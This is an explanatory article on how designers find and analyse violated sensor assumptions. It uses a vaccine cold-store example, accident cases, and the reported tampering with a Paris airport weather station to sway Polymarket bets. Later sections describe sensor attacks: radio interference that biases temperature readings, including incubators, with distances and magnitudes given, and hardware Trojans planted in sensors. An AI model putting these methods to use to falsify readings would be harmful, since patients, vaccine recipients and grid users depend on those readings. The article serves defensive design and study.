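# When a sensor does not report the true quantity: how designers find and analyse violated sensor assumptions

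## What a system assumes when it reads a sensor

A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as temperature, pressure or light, into a signal that a computer can use. Thermostats, aircraft, infusion pumps and driverless cars all depend on sensors because their software has no other access to the physical world. Designers usually reason about such systems as if each sensor reported the true quantity. For example, a line of code compares "temperature" with a limit, although the variable of that name holds only the sensor's reading. This works as long as the reading matches the actual temperature, but when the two differ, the software can do damage even if it runs exactly as its programmers intended.

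The *true quantity* is what the system needs to know about the world, and the *reading* is the number or image that the sensor sends to the software. A *sensor assumption* is the premise, stated or not, that the reading follows the true quantity closely enough to act on.

### The argument behind a design

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, has a compact way of showing where this premise sits. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separated the machine (a computer and its program) from the environment (the part of the world in which people will judge the machine's effects). Three descriptions follow. The requirement R is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment. The specification S is what the software must do, given its inputs. E collects what the designer takes to be true of the environment whatever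 the software does, sensors included. The design is sound if

S, E ⊨ R

where ⊨ means "entails": in every situation in which S and E both hold, R holds too.

Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the software can only switch a motor and detect whether a sensor in the shaft is on. It therefore relies on two facts about the environment. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and a rising car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops. So if the software cuts the motor when the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch low, which is good enough. If the sensor's bracket slips three inches down the shaft, the same program stops the car 3.25 inches below the floor, even though the program has no bugs.

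A vaccine cold store is a fuller example, with invented figures. A thermometer controls the cooling, and software sounds an alarm if a camera shows that the door has stayed open.

- R: the vaccine stays between 2 and 8 °C.
- S: the software runs the cooler whenever the reading exceeds 5 °C, and otherwise leaves it off.
- E: the reading is within 0.5 °C of the vaccine's temperature.

In *Requirements and Risks*, a lecture for software engineers, Kang limits what each kind of statement may mention. Requirements may mention only the world, specifications only what the world and the software share at their interface, and assumptions may mention both. R therefore mentions the vaccine but no thermometer, and S mentions a reading and a cooler but no vaccine. Only E mentions both the vaccine and the reading, so the whole case for the vaccine's safety depends on that line.

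The line as written is not quite enough, because Jackson insists that R must follow from S and E with no further knowledge of the environment, and the argument here uses some. When the reading crosses 5 °C, the vaccine is somewhere between 4.5 and 5.5 °C, but its temperature does not reverse at once. It stays between 2 and 8 °C only if it moves at most another 2.5 °C before switching the cooler takes effect, since 5.5 + 2.5 = 8 and 4.5 − 2.5 = 2. The cooler must also work, the surroundings must be warm enough to bring the temperature back up when the cooler is off, and the vaccine must already have been cold when it was put in. All of these assumptions belong in E, and trying to complete the proof is a good way to find them.

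Suppose the sensor assumption fails and everything else holds, so that the thermometer reads 4 °C too low. The software keeps the reading near 5 °C, as S requires, and the vaccine stays near 9 °C for as long as it is stored. The temperature log shows a steady 5 °C throughout. Automatic control generally has this problem because the controller drives the reading to its target, so a sensor error shifts the controlled quantity without appearing in the log.

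A system can still meet its requirement when an assumption fails. If the thermometer reads only 1 °C low and the temperature swings by no more than a degree around its average, the vaccine never passes 7 °C, so it is fine even though E is false. But the designer has lost the reason for expecting it to be fine, and the vaccine may get too warm on the next warm day.

Jackson distinguished failures of this kind from ordinary programming errors, and Kang's lecture suggests that they matter more, citing a 2007 investigation by the US National Research Council in which bugs in code accounted for only 3% of fatal software accidents. The lecture also lists other ways the argument can fail. The requirement may be mistaken, or the software may violate its specification. Less obviously, S and E may contradict each other. If E states that the cooler never runs for more than ten minutes in an hour, and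 S orders it to run through a hot afternoon, no situation satisfies both, and the entailment then holds for any R, even an absurd one. A surprisingly easy proof is therefore worth checking for a contradiction. In *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, Kang uses the term *deviation* for the case in which only E fails. A deviation is the difference between the environment the designer assumed and the one the system encounters.

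### What it takes for a sensor to be faithful

"The reading is within 0.5 °C of the vaccine" leaves out time and circumstances. Every thermometer takes a while to follow a change, and none works in a fire. A usable definition needs three things: an error bound ε, a longest delay D, and a set of operating conditions C. Write x(t) for the true quantity at time t and r(t) for the reading. A sensor is *faithful* if, at every time t at which the conditions C hold, there is some delay τ between 0 and D for which

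|r(t) − x(t − τ)| ≤ ε.

In words, the reading is close to the value the quantity had at some recent moment. JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, the online form of the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), treats the parts of this assumption separately, with entries for maximum permissible error, step response time and rated operating condition. Metrologists don't use the word "faithful" in this sense. In the vocabulary's French text, *fidélité* means precision, the agreement of repeated readings with one another, so a thermometer stuck at 4 °C has perfect *fidélité* whatever the true temperature.

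The definition connects to the simpler E through the speed at which the true quantity can change. If the vaccine's temperature never moves faster than v, then during a delay of at most D it moves by at most vD, and therefore

|r(t) − x(t)| ≤ ε + vD.

If ε = 0.3 °C, D = 10 minutes and v = 0.02 °C per minute (again constructed figures), the sum is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 °C, exactly the bound given by E. But this value of v applies only while the cold store's door is shut. When the door is open, the vaccine warms faster and the argument no longer holds, even though the thermometer works as well as before. The camera checks whether the door is shut, which is one of the conditions on which the thermometer's usefulness depends. This check assumes that the image shows the doorway as it was within the last few seconds.

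A running system also cannot know the error ε, because a system that could compute r − x would not need the thermometer. The vocabulary's third edition, JCGM (2012), by a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies, defines measurement error as the measured value minus a reference value, and notes that the error is not known when the reference is the true value. A manufacturer can instead state an uncertainty, which describes the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the quantity. This may be a standard deviation, or the half-width of an interval with a stated probability of containing the value. A designer who copies "± 0.3 °C" from a data sheet into E therefore treats an uncertainty as a guaranteed limit on the error. If the figure is a 95% interval, and errors are independent from one reading to the next, a thermometer that reports once a minute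 will be off by more than 0.3 °C in about 72 of a day's 1,440 readings.

### From the quantity to the decision

Several steps lie between the vaccine and the decision to cool, and any of them can make the result wrong. Metrologists call the middle part of this path a measuring chain. JCGM's *measuring chain* entry defines it as the elements that form a single path for the signal from a sensor to an output element, and gives the example of a microphone, an attenuator, a filter, an amplifier and a voltmeter. For a designer, the path also includes the steps before the sensor and after the output element.

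The thermometer senses the temperature at its tip, in a spot someone chose to represent the vaccine. The sensing element, for instance a strip of metal whose electrical resistance rises with temperature, takes some minutes to respond. An amplifier turns the small change in resistance into a voltage large enough to use, but can add an offset or stretch the scale. A digitiser then rounds the voltage to a whole number. With 10 bits it has 1,024 steps to cover its range, so if the range runs from −40 to 60 °C, each step is just under 0.1 °C wide and rounding adds an error of up to 0.05 °C. Transmission carries the number to the controller, but can delay it, lose it, or deliver a number from another source instead. Finally, the software interprets the number it receives as the vaccine's temperature in degrees Celsius and acts on it.

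These steps share the error bound. In the cold store, the allowances are 0.1 °C for the probe's placement, 0.1 °C for the element, and 0.05 °C each for the amplifier and the digitiser, which add up to the full 0.3 °C. The technician who mounts the probe determines whether the first allowance is kept, and the factory that makes the element determines the second, though the people involved may never meet. When a calibration laboratory tests the probe in a stirred bath, it checks the element but not the placement or the digitiser.

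A camera has the same structure: a viewpoint, a lens and light-sensitive chip, electronics that amplify and digitise, a network link, and software that classifies the picture as "open" or "closed". The last step must do far more than it does for a thermometer, because a simple comparison cannot extract a door's state from a million pixel values.

### The forms of a false reading

False readings take a few basic forms, whatever their cause. The table gives each form as an equation and applies it to the cold store, with S unchanged and random noise left out.

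| Form | Equation | What happens to the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | r(t) = x(t) + b | With b = −4 °C it settles near 9 °C |
| Gain error | r(t) = a·x(t), with a ≠ 1 | With a = 0.6 it settles near 8.3 °C |
| Drift | r(t) = x(t) + k·t | With k = −0.1 °C per week it warms by 0.1 °C a week |
| Stuck reading | r(t) = c from some moment on | With c = 4 °C the cooler never starts again |
| Delay | r(t) = x(t − τ), with τ > D | With τ = 3 hours and warming of 1.2 °C an hour, the cooler starts at 8.6 °C |
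| Missing reading | r(t) has no value | It depends on what the software does with a blank |
| Replay | r(t) = x(t − T), with old readings in place of new | The cooler runs to the needs of some earlier day |

An error measured at a single temperature other than 0 °C could come from a bias or a gain error. A test in melting ice, where x = 0, reveals a bias but misses a gain error completely, so calibration needs at least two points. Drift is a bias that grows, and it is dangerous because it is slow. At 0.1 °C a week, the reading leaves a tolerance of 0.5 °C after five weeks, but the vaccine's average temperature takes thirty weeks to reach 8 °C. The assumption is therefore false for twenty-five weeks before anything goes wrong.

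Delay and replay share an equation, but a delayed reading eventually shows the effect of switching on the cooler, while a replayed one never does. Replay also implies a source of old readings. This is usually a person who saved them, although a faulty buffer that resends the same hour of data would produce the same numbers.

A missing reading can go unnoticed because the software has to put something in its place. Many programs use a special value, "not a number", and any test of whether that value exceeds 5 comes out false. The cooler therefore stays off, just as it would if the reading were stuck at 4 °C. If the programmer fills the gap with 0 instead, the cooler still stays off, and the log shows an ordinary number where the reading is missing.

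Random noise is easier to reduce than systematic error. JCGM divides measurement error into a random component, which varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and a systematic component, which stays constant or varies predictably. Averaging 100 independent readings cuts the spread of the random component to a tenth, but it does not reduce a bias that is the same in every reading.

### Misreporting, the wrong quantity, and misinterpretation

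After an accident people tend to say that "the sensor was wrong". The phrase covers three different situations, and they call for different repairs.

In the simplest case, the sensor misreports the quantity it is meant to measure. The crew of AeroPerú Flight 603 did not know their altitude and flew into the sea. According to *Sensor quality*, a short web reference on system design, the cause was tape that a maintenance worker had left over the ports through which the instruments sense outside air pressure. The cold-store thermometer that reads 4 °C low is another example.

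A sensor can also work correctly but measure something other than what the system needs to know. The best-known case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened to let off excess pressure, as it should have done, and then stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the US nuclear regulator's official account, so the staff did not realise that cooling water was escaping as steam. The light on the panel correctly showed whether electric power was holding the valve open. That power had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

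That same morning, the operators also had no instrument to show whether water covered the core, because in normal operation the reactor vessel was always full. They relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a separate tank connected to the cooling system, and wrongly assumed that the core was covered as long as this level was high enough. According to the NRC, the emergency water threatened to fill the pressurizer completely, so they cut back the flow, and the core overheated. In both cases one quantity stood in for another, which was safe enough in normal operation, but the link between them broke in the emergency, when the operators needed it.

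Kang's lecture uses the same terms to analyse the crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904, which ran off a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. In his simplified version of the aircraft's logic, the requirement (R) was that reverse thrust, which slows the plane after landing, should be available if and only if the plane is on the ground. The specification (S) made it available if and only if the wheels were turning. The assumption linking the two (E) was that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is on the ground. On the wet runway the wheels did not turn, so the software overrode the pilot, and a more accurate wheel sensor would not have prevented this.

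The remaining possibility is misinterpretation, where the reading is correct but the software interprets it wrongly. Suppose a technician replaces the cold-store thermometer with one that transmits degrees Fahrenheit. When the store is at its target of 5 °C, the thermometer sends 41. Because 41 is above 5, the software runs the cooler until the reading falls to 5 °F, which is −15 °C.

In terms of the argument, misreporting and sensing the wrong quantity are both failures of E, while misinterpretation is usually a failure of S. The type of failure affects whether adding a second sensor would help. A second thermometer beside the first would help if the first were biased. At Three Mile Island, a second light on the same circuit would have shown the same thing as the first; the operators needed a sensor that measured the valve's position. Adding a second thermometer that also sends Fahrenheit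 would not keep the vaccine from freezing.

### How often designers state the assumption

Since so much depends on E, one might expect published safety arguments to state what they need from their sensors. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) examines whether they do. It covers 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, as in robots, vehicles and plants. Of these papers, 43 dealt with verification, 36 with control and 25 with runtime assurance, which is the checking of a system while it operates. Every paper offered some guarantee, for instance that a vehicle stays inside a safe region. Li and colleagues extracted 321 guarantees and the 423 assumptions under which they were asserted, then sorted them by grounded-theory coding, a method in which researchers derive categories from the material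 and revise them until new cases fit. Since one assumption could carry several labels, the shares that follow are out of 637 labels.

Assumptions about the mathematical model made up 53.8% of the total. Assumptions about sensing (noise, delay, calibration, error bounds) and perception (the reliability of learned software that interprets the scene) together made up 8.5%, or about 54 labels. Perception accounted for a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance or feasibility guarantees. One would expect the opposite, given how often a missed obstacle leads to harm. Li and colleagues conclude that both kinds of assumption are "underspecified", and that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so.

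They single out a paper on safety control with missing measurements as a good example. Its proof holds only if at most k measurements are missing in every window of m. The cold store could use an assumption of the same form. With one reading a minute and at most five missing in any sixty, the newest reading is never more than five minutes older than it would otherwise be. At 0.02 °C per minute, that delay uses at most 0.1 °C of the error budget.

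The low percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. A proof may need ten assumptions about its model and one about its sensor, and state all eleven properly. A count of the papers that omit a necessary sensing assumption would be better evidence, but the survey only compares shares. The survey also acknowledges that its broadest label, for the abstract model, may include some assumptions about sensing, and that page limits could explain some of the omissions. However, the sampled papers all aim to prove something, and everyday engineering documents are unlikely to state their assumptions more carefully.

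It is also hard to decide whether perception belongs in the specification or among the assumptions. Kang's lecture, describing a lane-keeping assistant, puts "lane detector accurately identifies lane markings" in the specification, as something the software must do. Li and colleagues count the reliability of such a detector among the assumptions. Their choice seems better for learned software, because whether a white streak is a lane marking is a fact about the road, and no programmer can check from the pixels alone that the detector gets it right.

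The survey excluded security papers for practical reasons, and only 1% of the guarantees in its sample concerned security, so it offers little evidence about deliberate deception. Researchers who study attacks have more reason than most to write down what they assume about a sensor, and may well do so better. For other researchers, Li and colleagues recommend stating the limits on noise, lost readings and delay that a guarantee relies on, along with the lowest acceptable detection rate for anything safety-critical, and then showing how the guarantee changes as those limits loosen.

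## How a temperature reading comes apart from the temperature

A designer has to know where a sensor's error comes from before they can put limits on it. Any part of the cold store's measuring chain can exceed its share of the error budget, sometimes by a factor of ten or a hundred. The cold-store figures below are again invented, but the physics is standard.

### Placement and local heating

A thermometer measures its own temperature. This is usually close to the temperature of the surrounding air because the two exchange heat, but the probe also exchanges radiant heat with every surface it faces. When these flows balance, the probe settles at

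T(probe) = (a·T(air) + w·T(wall)) / (a + w)

where a and w express how readily heat passes between the probe and the air, and between the probe and the wall. Suppose the air is at 5 °C, the wall next to the compressor is at 8 °C, and a is twice w. The probe then settles at 6 °C. That error is ten times the 0.1 °C allowed for placement. A fan helps, because moving air raises a. Sunlight makes things worse by adding heat directly, which is why outdoor thermometers sit inside ventilated white shelters.

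Even an accurate air probe measures the temperature at only one spot. If the probe hangs near the cooling outlet and the boxes by the door are 3 °C warmer, a controller that holds the probe at 5 °C will keep the boxes at 8 °C. A designer can find such differences by leaving a dozen thermometers around the store for a few days. If the warmest and coldest places are far apart, as is likely, a single probe can't monitor both the upper and the lower limit.

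### Two evenings at Charles de Gaulle airport

A weather station's readings have to represent far more air than a cold store holds. In April 2026, Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, used a single automatic station at Charles de Gaulle airport to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Météo-France, the national weather service, runs the station.

Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the station's temperature reading suddenly rose by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and by 5 °C on the evening of 15 April. Both jumps produced the station's highest reading of the day. On 15 April the reading had reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9 °C before it rose to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. The humidity dropped sharply at about the same time.

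DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes an account, less than a month old, that bet $735 on the temperature reaching 21 °C on 6 April and won nearly $14,000. The account won another $2,200 by betting that the day's high would not be 18 °C, the consensus forecast. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a trader bet $119 on the temperature for 15 April, made a profit of $21,398, and then deleted the account. The contracts for the two days drew about $1.4 million in total, each more than twice the usual volume for a Paris temperature bet that month.

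Bettors, amateur meteorologists and Ruben Hallali, who runs a Paris weather company, noticed the odd readings. Hallali watches the station's data because the company certifies them for insurance policies that pay out when a measured condition occurs. Hallali told DL News that the jump was "absent from every neighbouring observation", and the analytics firm Bubblemaps also found no other station in the area that had recorded it. Météo-France examined the data, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport gendarmerie for tampering with an automated data-processing system. The agency said it had acted on the data and on "physical findings" concerning one of its instruments.

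On 19 April Polymarket switched to a station at Paris-Le Bourget airport. It neither cancelled the earlier contracts nor refunded the bets, according to Mealha (2026), in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to the national office for combating cybercrime. Both dates come from ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), in which the French gambling regulator announced in July that it had ordered internet providers to block Polymarket. The regulator still wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked". No arrest has become public.

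Nobody has established what made the readings rise. Users of online forums suggested a hairdryer or a lighter, and Hallali thinks a portable heat source near the housing would have been enough. Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* presents the hairdryer as the agency's own finding, but the agency statement it quotes doesn't mention one. The article also quotes Sebastien Brana of Infoclimat, a weather association, as saying that "work done on the station's shelter" had caused the abnormal readings. Brana could have meant either maintenance or tampering.

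The drop in humidity suggests that something warmed the air around the instruments. When air warms from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without gaining or losing moisture, its relative humidity falls by about a quarter. An electrical fault in the thermometer alone would not normally affect a separate humidity sensor. The thermometer may therefore have correctly measured the air in its housing, even though that air no longer represented the airport, let alone Paris. If so, a more accurate thermometer would not have prevented the misleading maximum.

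A check for impossible values would not have caught it either. The station's climate summary, *Fiche climatologique*, gives an average daily maximum of 15.8 °C for April and a record of 28.6 °C, so 21.9 °C is normal for a warm April day. The reading was suspicious because of how fast the temperature changed, when it changed, and how it compared with readings from neighbouring stations.

The bet was easy to manipulate because it depended on the daily maximum, which a few minutes of heat can set for the whole day. A reading 5 °C too high for half an hour would have raised the day's average by only 0.1 °C. Polymarket's move to Le Bourget did not fix this problem. The bets still depend on one station, so anyone who wants to change the result still needs to reach only one instrument.

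Hallali said weather stations are "designed to measure the atmosphere, not to resist deliberate interference". One of the operating conditions C in the definition of a faithful sensor had always been that nobody stood to gain from warming the thermometer. That condition failed once people could bet on the reading, although the station itself had not changed. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the same data for take-offs, landings and the choice of runway, so a reading falsified to win a bet could also have affected aircraft.

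### Thermal lag

Even in the right place, a probe takes time to warm up or cool down. In the simplest model, the reading r moves towards the true temperature x at a rate proportional to the gap between them:

dr/dt = (x − r) / L

The constant L is the sensor's time constant. After a sudden change, the reading covers 63% of the gap in a time L and 95% in 3L. Suppose that L is 10 minutes and that someone opens the cold-store door, so that the air at the probe jumps from 5 to 15 °C. After t minutes the probe reads

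r = 15 − 10·e^(−t/10)

It passes 8 °C after 3.6 minutes and shows 11.3 °C after ten, when the air has been at 15 °C the whole time.

A gradual change is easier to deal with. If the temperature rises steadily at v degrees per minute, the reading eventually lags it by L minutes and is too low by vL degrees. For this probe, the lag alone uses up the whole allowance for delay in the cold store's error bound.

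But a slow probe is sometimes better, because the vaccine also changes temperature slowly. Suppose a vial has a time constant of an hour and the door stays open for ten minutes with the air at 15 °C. The vial warms from 5 to only 6.5 °C. A bare probe with a time constant of one minute would read 15 °C and set off an alarm even though the vaccine is safe. If the designer puts the probe in a small bottle of liquid that warms about as slowly as a vial, the reading follows the vaccine's temperature more closely and the air's less closely. Whether a reading is wrong depends on whether the system needs the temperature of the vaccine or of the air.

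Software can also undo the lag by rearranging the equation to x = r + L·dr/dt, but this amplifies noise. With L at ten minutes and one reading a minute, a random jump of 0.05 °C between two readings becomes a jump of 0.5 °C in the estimate. The correction also needs the right value of L, which changes if somebody moves the probe from still air into a fan's airstream.

### Ageing and wiring

Most electrical thermometers turn a change in temperature into a very small electrical change, so small faults elsewhere in the circuit can look like changes in temperature. A common platinum sensor has a resistance of 100 ohms at 0 °C and gains about 0.39 ohms per degree. The electronics compare this resistance with that of a reference resistor. If the reference changes by 0.1% as it ages, the reading shifts by about a quarter of a degree. The platinum can also age, for instance when vibration strains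 the wire or impurities reach it.

Regular calibration reveals this drift and gives a rough idea of its rate. Suppose the cold store's probe read 0.02 °C too high at last year's calibration and 0.08 °C too high at this year's. At that rate, its error will reach the 0.1 °C allowance in another four months, so a yearly check is too infrequent. If a calibration finds the probe already outside its allowance, every reading since the previous calibration is in doubt, because the technician can't tell when the error exceeded the limit.

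Wiring faults can cause much larger errors. If the electronics measure the platinum sensor through two wires, the measured resistance includes that of the wires and contacts. A corroded plug that adds 0.39 ohms makes the store look one degree too warm, and the controller overcools the vaccine. Moisture has the opposite effect, since it lets some current bypass the sensor. A leakage path of 10,000 ohms makes the reading about 2.6 °C too low. A four-wire connection, in which one pair of wires carries the current and the other measures the voltage, removes the error from the corroded plug but not from the moisture.

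A complete break in the wire is easier to detect, but the harm it does depends on the type of sensor. Platinum's resistance rises with temperature, so in a circuit designed for a platinum sensor, the enormous resistance of a broken wire registers as extreme heat, and the cooler runs until the vaccine freezes. Many thermistors, which are sensors made of metal oxides, lose resistance as they warm, so the same break registers as extreme cold and the cooler stays off. A designer who swaps one type for the other therefore has to work out the effect of a broken wire again.

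A thermocouple consists of two different metals joined at one end, and its voltage depends on the difference in temperature between that joint and the terminals at the other end. The electronics must therefore also measure the temperature of the terminals and add it to that difference. If the terminal measurement is 2 °C too low, so is the result. If an installer swaps the two wires, the electronics get the sign of the difference wrong. With the terminals at 20 °C and the vaccine at 5 °C, they add 15 °C instead of subtracting it, and get 35 °C. The controller then turns on the cooler, which increases the difference and raises the reading further, and the vaccine freezes.

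### Interference that an amplifier turns into a steady error

*Trick or Heat?* (Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that radio waves reaching a sensor's amplifier can shift the temperature reading by a steady amount that an attacker can choose.

The effect comes from the transistors at the amplifier's input. Engineers call it rectification, because it converts a rapidly alternating voltage into a constant one. In one common type of transistor, the current grows exponentially with the voltage v:

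I = I₀·e^(v/V_T) ≈ I₀·(1 + v/V_T + v²/(2V_T²))

Here I₀ is the normal current and V_T is a constant of about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Suppose interference adds a ripple of height V, so that v = V·cos(ωt). The second term in the brackets goes up as much as it goes down and averages to zero. The third contains a square, which is never negative and averages to V²/2. The average current therefore rises by

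ΔI = (I₀/4)·(V/V_T)²

A ripple of 5 millivolts raises the average current by about 1%, and doubling the ripple quadruples the rise. Later stages of the circuit filter out the ripple but let the higher average through, so the software receives what looks like an ordinary bias. In a complete circuit, the error can be positive or negative, depending on the frequency of the interference.

Tu and colleagues first built a test circuit and raised and lowered its output in steady steps. They then controlled a thermocouple's reading from a metre away so precisely that its graph spelled "HI". Finally, they tested ten commercial devices. The table gives the largest shifts they produced at 10 centimetres and the farthest distance at which they could still shift the reading by half a degree.

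| Device tested by Tu and colleagues | Largest rise and fall at 0.1 m | Reach for a 0.5 °C shift |
|---|---|---|
| Infant incubator | +58.4 °C, −15.9 °C | 5.8 m (estimated) |
| Fisherbrand recording thermometer | +37 °C, −22 °C | 3.4 m (estimated) |
| Thomas recording thermometer | +16 °C, −50 °C | 1.6 m |
| Laboratory oven | +42.4 °C, −2.8 °C | 3.3 m |
| Laboratory refrigerator-incubator | +0.9 °C, −3.3 °C | 0.6 m |
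| Thermal test chamber | +3.35 °C, −2.88 °C | 0.3 m |
| 3D printer | +10 °C, no fall recorded | 0.25 m |
| Controller with thermocouple | over +78 °C, no fall recorded | 11.5 m (estimated) |
| Controller with thermistor | no rise recorded, −10.6 °C | 0.9 m |
| Controller with platinum sensor | over +80.9 °C, no fall recorded | 16.2 m (estimated) |

The type of sensor predicts the size of the error poorly. When the researchers connected a platinum sensor to a separate amplifier board, they could not produce a stable shift in the reading by radio, yet the controller with a platinum sensor had the largest error and was affected from the greatest distance. Metal casing seems to matter more. The readings of the refrigerator and the test chamber, both well shielded, shifted by only a few degrees even at 10 centimetres. A designer therefore has to test the finished device with its casing and cables,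 because a data sheet for the sensor alone gives little information about this risk.

In the mode the researchers tested, the infant incubator heats or cools its cabin to keep the baby's skin at a set temperature. When interference made the skin reading too low, the incubator heated the cabin to 38.5 °C in less than ten minutes. When the reading was too high, the cabin fell below 32 °C in about half an hour and eventually reached 29 °C. Nurses commonly check a newborn's temperature by hand every four hours. Between checks, either error could cause serious harm, including seizures from overheating or breathing and heart problems from cold.

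None of the incubator's three alarms went off. The first compares the skin reading with the set temperature, but the controller keeps the two close even when the reading is wrong. The second detects a disconnected or short-circuited probe, and this probe was neither. The third uses a separate air sensor and goes off above 38.5 °C, which limited how hot the cabin could get unnoticed. The incubator had no equivalent alarm for cold air.

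Clinics use recording thermometers like these two to monitor vaccines. From half a metre away, the researchers made one of them show 49 °C or 20 °C when the temperature was 26 °C. Such a false record could lead staff to throw away good vaccine or, worse, give patients spoiled vaccine. In the test chamber, the readings from two thermocouples in different places shifted by similar amounts at the same time, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

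These were laboratory demonstrations, based on the assumption that the attacker can see the device's display or indicator lights while adjusting the signal. The error shrinks with the square of the distance. At the longest distances in the table it is only half a degree, although that is the entire tolerance for the cold store. An ordinary radio transmitter in the wrong place can also cause the error by accident.

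Shielding and filters reduce the problem, but a casing needs openings for displays, plugs and ventilation, and many filters work poorly at radio frequencies. Tu and colleagues therefore propose adding a small receiver that monitors the frequency bands that affect a particular device for interference. The software could then treat the temperature reading as unreliable while the interference lasts. Their prototype detected a test signal from three metres away.

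### A checklist of unintended paths

Researchers have found many attacks of this kind, mostly one sensor at a time. In *SoK*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put them into a common framework. They call the response a sensor is designed to give its *in-band* mapping, such as a microphone turning audible sound into a recording. Any other route from the physical world to the sensor's output is *out-of-band*, and they distinguish two types.

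An *out-of-range* signal is of the right physical kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency. For example, some microphones respond to ultrasound. A very strong signal can overload an amplifier and clip the top of the wave more than the bottom, which leaves a steady error. A signal that repeats too fast for the digitiser can appear in the readings as a slow one. This is called aliasing. If the cold store takes a reading every 60 seconds and a fan warms the probe slightly every 61 seconds, the log shows a smooth wave about an hour long that doesn't exist.

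A *cross-field* signal is a different physical kind from the one the sensor is meant to measure, such as laser light that makes a microphone register speech. The attack on temperature sensors involves both types. The wires pick up radio waves, which is a cross-field effect, and the amplifier then responds to a frequency far outside its intended range.

Xiao and colleagues organise the possibilities in a seven-by-seven matrix, with a row and a column for each form of signal: acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical. Each cell stands for a conversion from one form to another. A sensor is vulnerable if some chain of conversions can turn a signal that can reach it into an electrical signal that changes its output. In the laser attack on microphones, the chain runs from optical to thermal to mechanical to electrical.

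A designer can go through the matrix for each part of the sensor, asking which forms of energy could reach that part and what they could turn into. The framework concerns attacks, but the same chains also describe accidents. For the cold store's thermometer, the list might begin like this:

| Chain of conversions | How it could happen | What the designer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Optical → thermal → electrical | Sunlight through the open door warms the probe | Shade the probe and test it at that time of day |
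| Electrical → thermal → electrical | The measuring current heats the sensing element | Use a smaller current or short pulses |
| Magnetic → electrical | The compressor motor induces a voltage in the cable | Twist the wires together and move the cable |
| Electromagnetic → electrical | A radio signal enters through the cable | Add shielding and test near transmitters |
| Mechanical → electrical | Vibration strains the platinum wire | Mount the probe away from the compressor |

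The 49 cells can be combined into 156 chains of one to three conversions that start with a non-electrical form of energy and end with electrical energy, if no form occurs twice in a chain. Most of these chains are far too weak to matter in a thermometer, so the designer needs to estimate the size of each effect and compare it with the error budget. Xiao and colleagues also record the stage at which a weakness can enter: the choice of sensing element, circuit design, packaging and assembly, or testing and calibration. Knowing the stage helps the designer decide who should deal with the weakness.

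The matrix leaves out some faults in the chain from vaccine to software, such as a loose wire or an ageing resistor, because they are not incoming signals. The framework also leaves out what probably happened at Charles de Gaulle, if someone did warm the air there. Heat at 21.9 °C is the kind and amount of signal that a weather station's thermometer should respond to, so the false maximum would have come through the in-band mapping. Checking every unintended path would not reveal this problem, so a designer also has to consider who can reach the probe.

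### Sensors altered before delivery

The attacks described so far use weaknesses that the manufacturer left in the sensor by accident. Someone in the supply chain could also add a weakness on purpose, in the form of a hidden malicious circuit called a *hardware Trojan*. It has a trigger, which activates the circuit only under a rare condition, and a payload, which does the damage.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SenTrojan*, built such circuits into the analogue electronics of 14 sensors covering six physical principles. The trigger is an external physical signal, such as sound, light or radio waves, so the attacker needs no access to the software. One design adds a small circuit that recognises the signal. The other adjusts the sensor's existing components so that an effect like rectification becomes strong enough to exploit. Once triggered, the sensor can report a constant false value,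 report values the attacker chooses, or stop working.

Ordinary interference causes a false reading only while the transmission lasts, but a constant false value can persist after the outside signal ends, until somebody resets or replaces the sensor. Altering a sensor can also make it vulnerable to interference it would otherwise have resisted, so a designer who tests one unaltered sample cannot assume that the others are resistant.

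Inspecting the delivered sensor may not help much either. On average, the triggers worked more than 95% of the time, and the altered sensors' drift, noise and response time differed from normal by less than 5%. If unaltered sensors of the same model vary by as much, inspectors can't identify an altered one from those measurements. The design that recognises a signal also activates only after the signal has lasted longer than a typical factory test, and it never activated by mistake in the experiments.

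A temperature sensor's readings can trigger an attack while staying within the normal range. Achamyeleh, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Rate Manipulation Attacks on Power Grid Security*, designed a hidden circuit that responds to how fast a temperature signal changes. Manufacturers test equipment at many temperatures but seldom at many rates of change, so their tests are unlikely to activate the circuit. Once activated, it interferes with a solar inverter, which converts the output of solar panels into alternating current for the grid. In an experiment on a commercial inverter kit, the attack destroyed a chip that drives the power electronics. In a simulation, one compromised 100-kilowatt inverter led to a blackout, but the simulated grid was a small test network with 13 connection points, and a real grid has far more capacity to absorb such a disturbance.

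Adding a second thermometer and discarding the reading that disagrees would not stop this attack. The first sensor's signal triggers the hidden circuit before any software compares the two readings, so the circuit acts on the inverter whichever reading the software keeps.

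## How camera input is degraded, manipulated or replaced

The cold store's camera only has to show whether the door is open. This is a yes-or-no question, so the thermometer's error bound ε has no direct counterpart. A designer can instead specify how often, and for how long at a time, the software may classify an open door as closed. The conditions C then have to cover the lighting, the state of the lens and the position of the camera.

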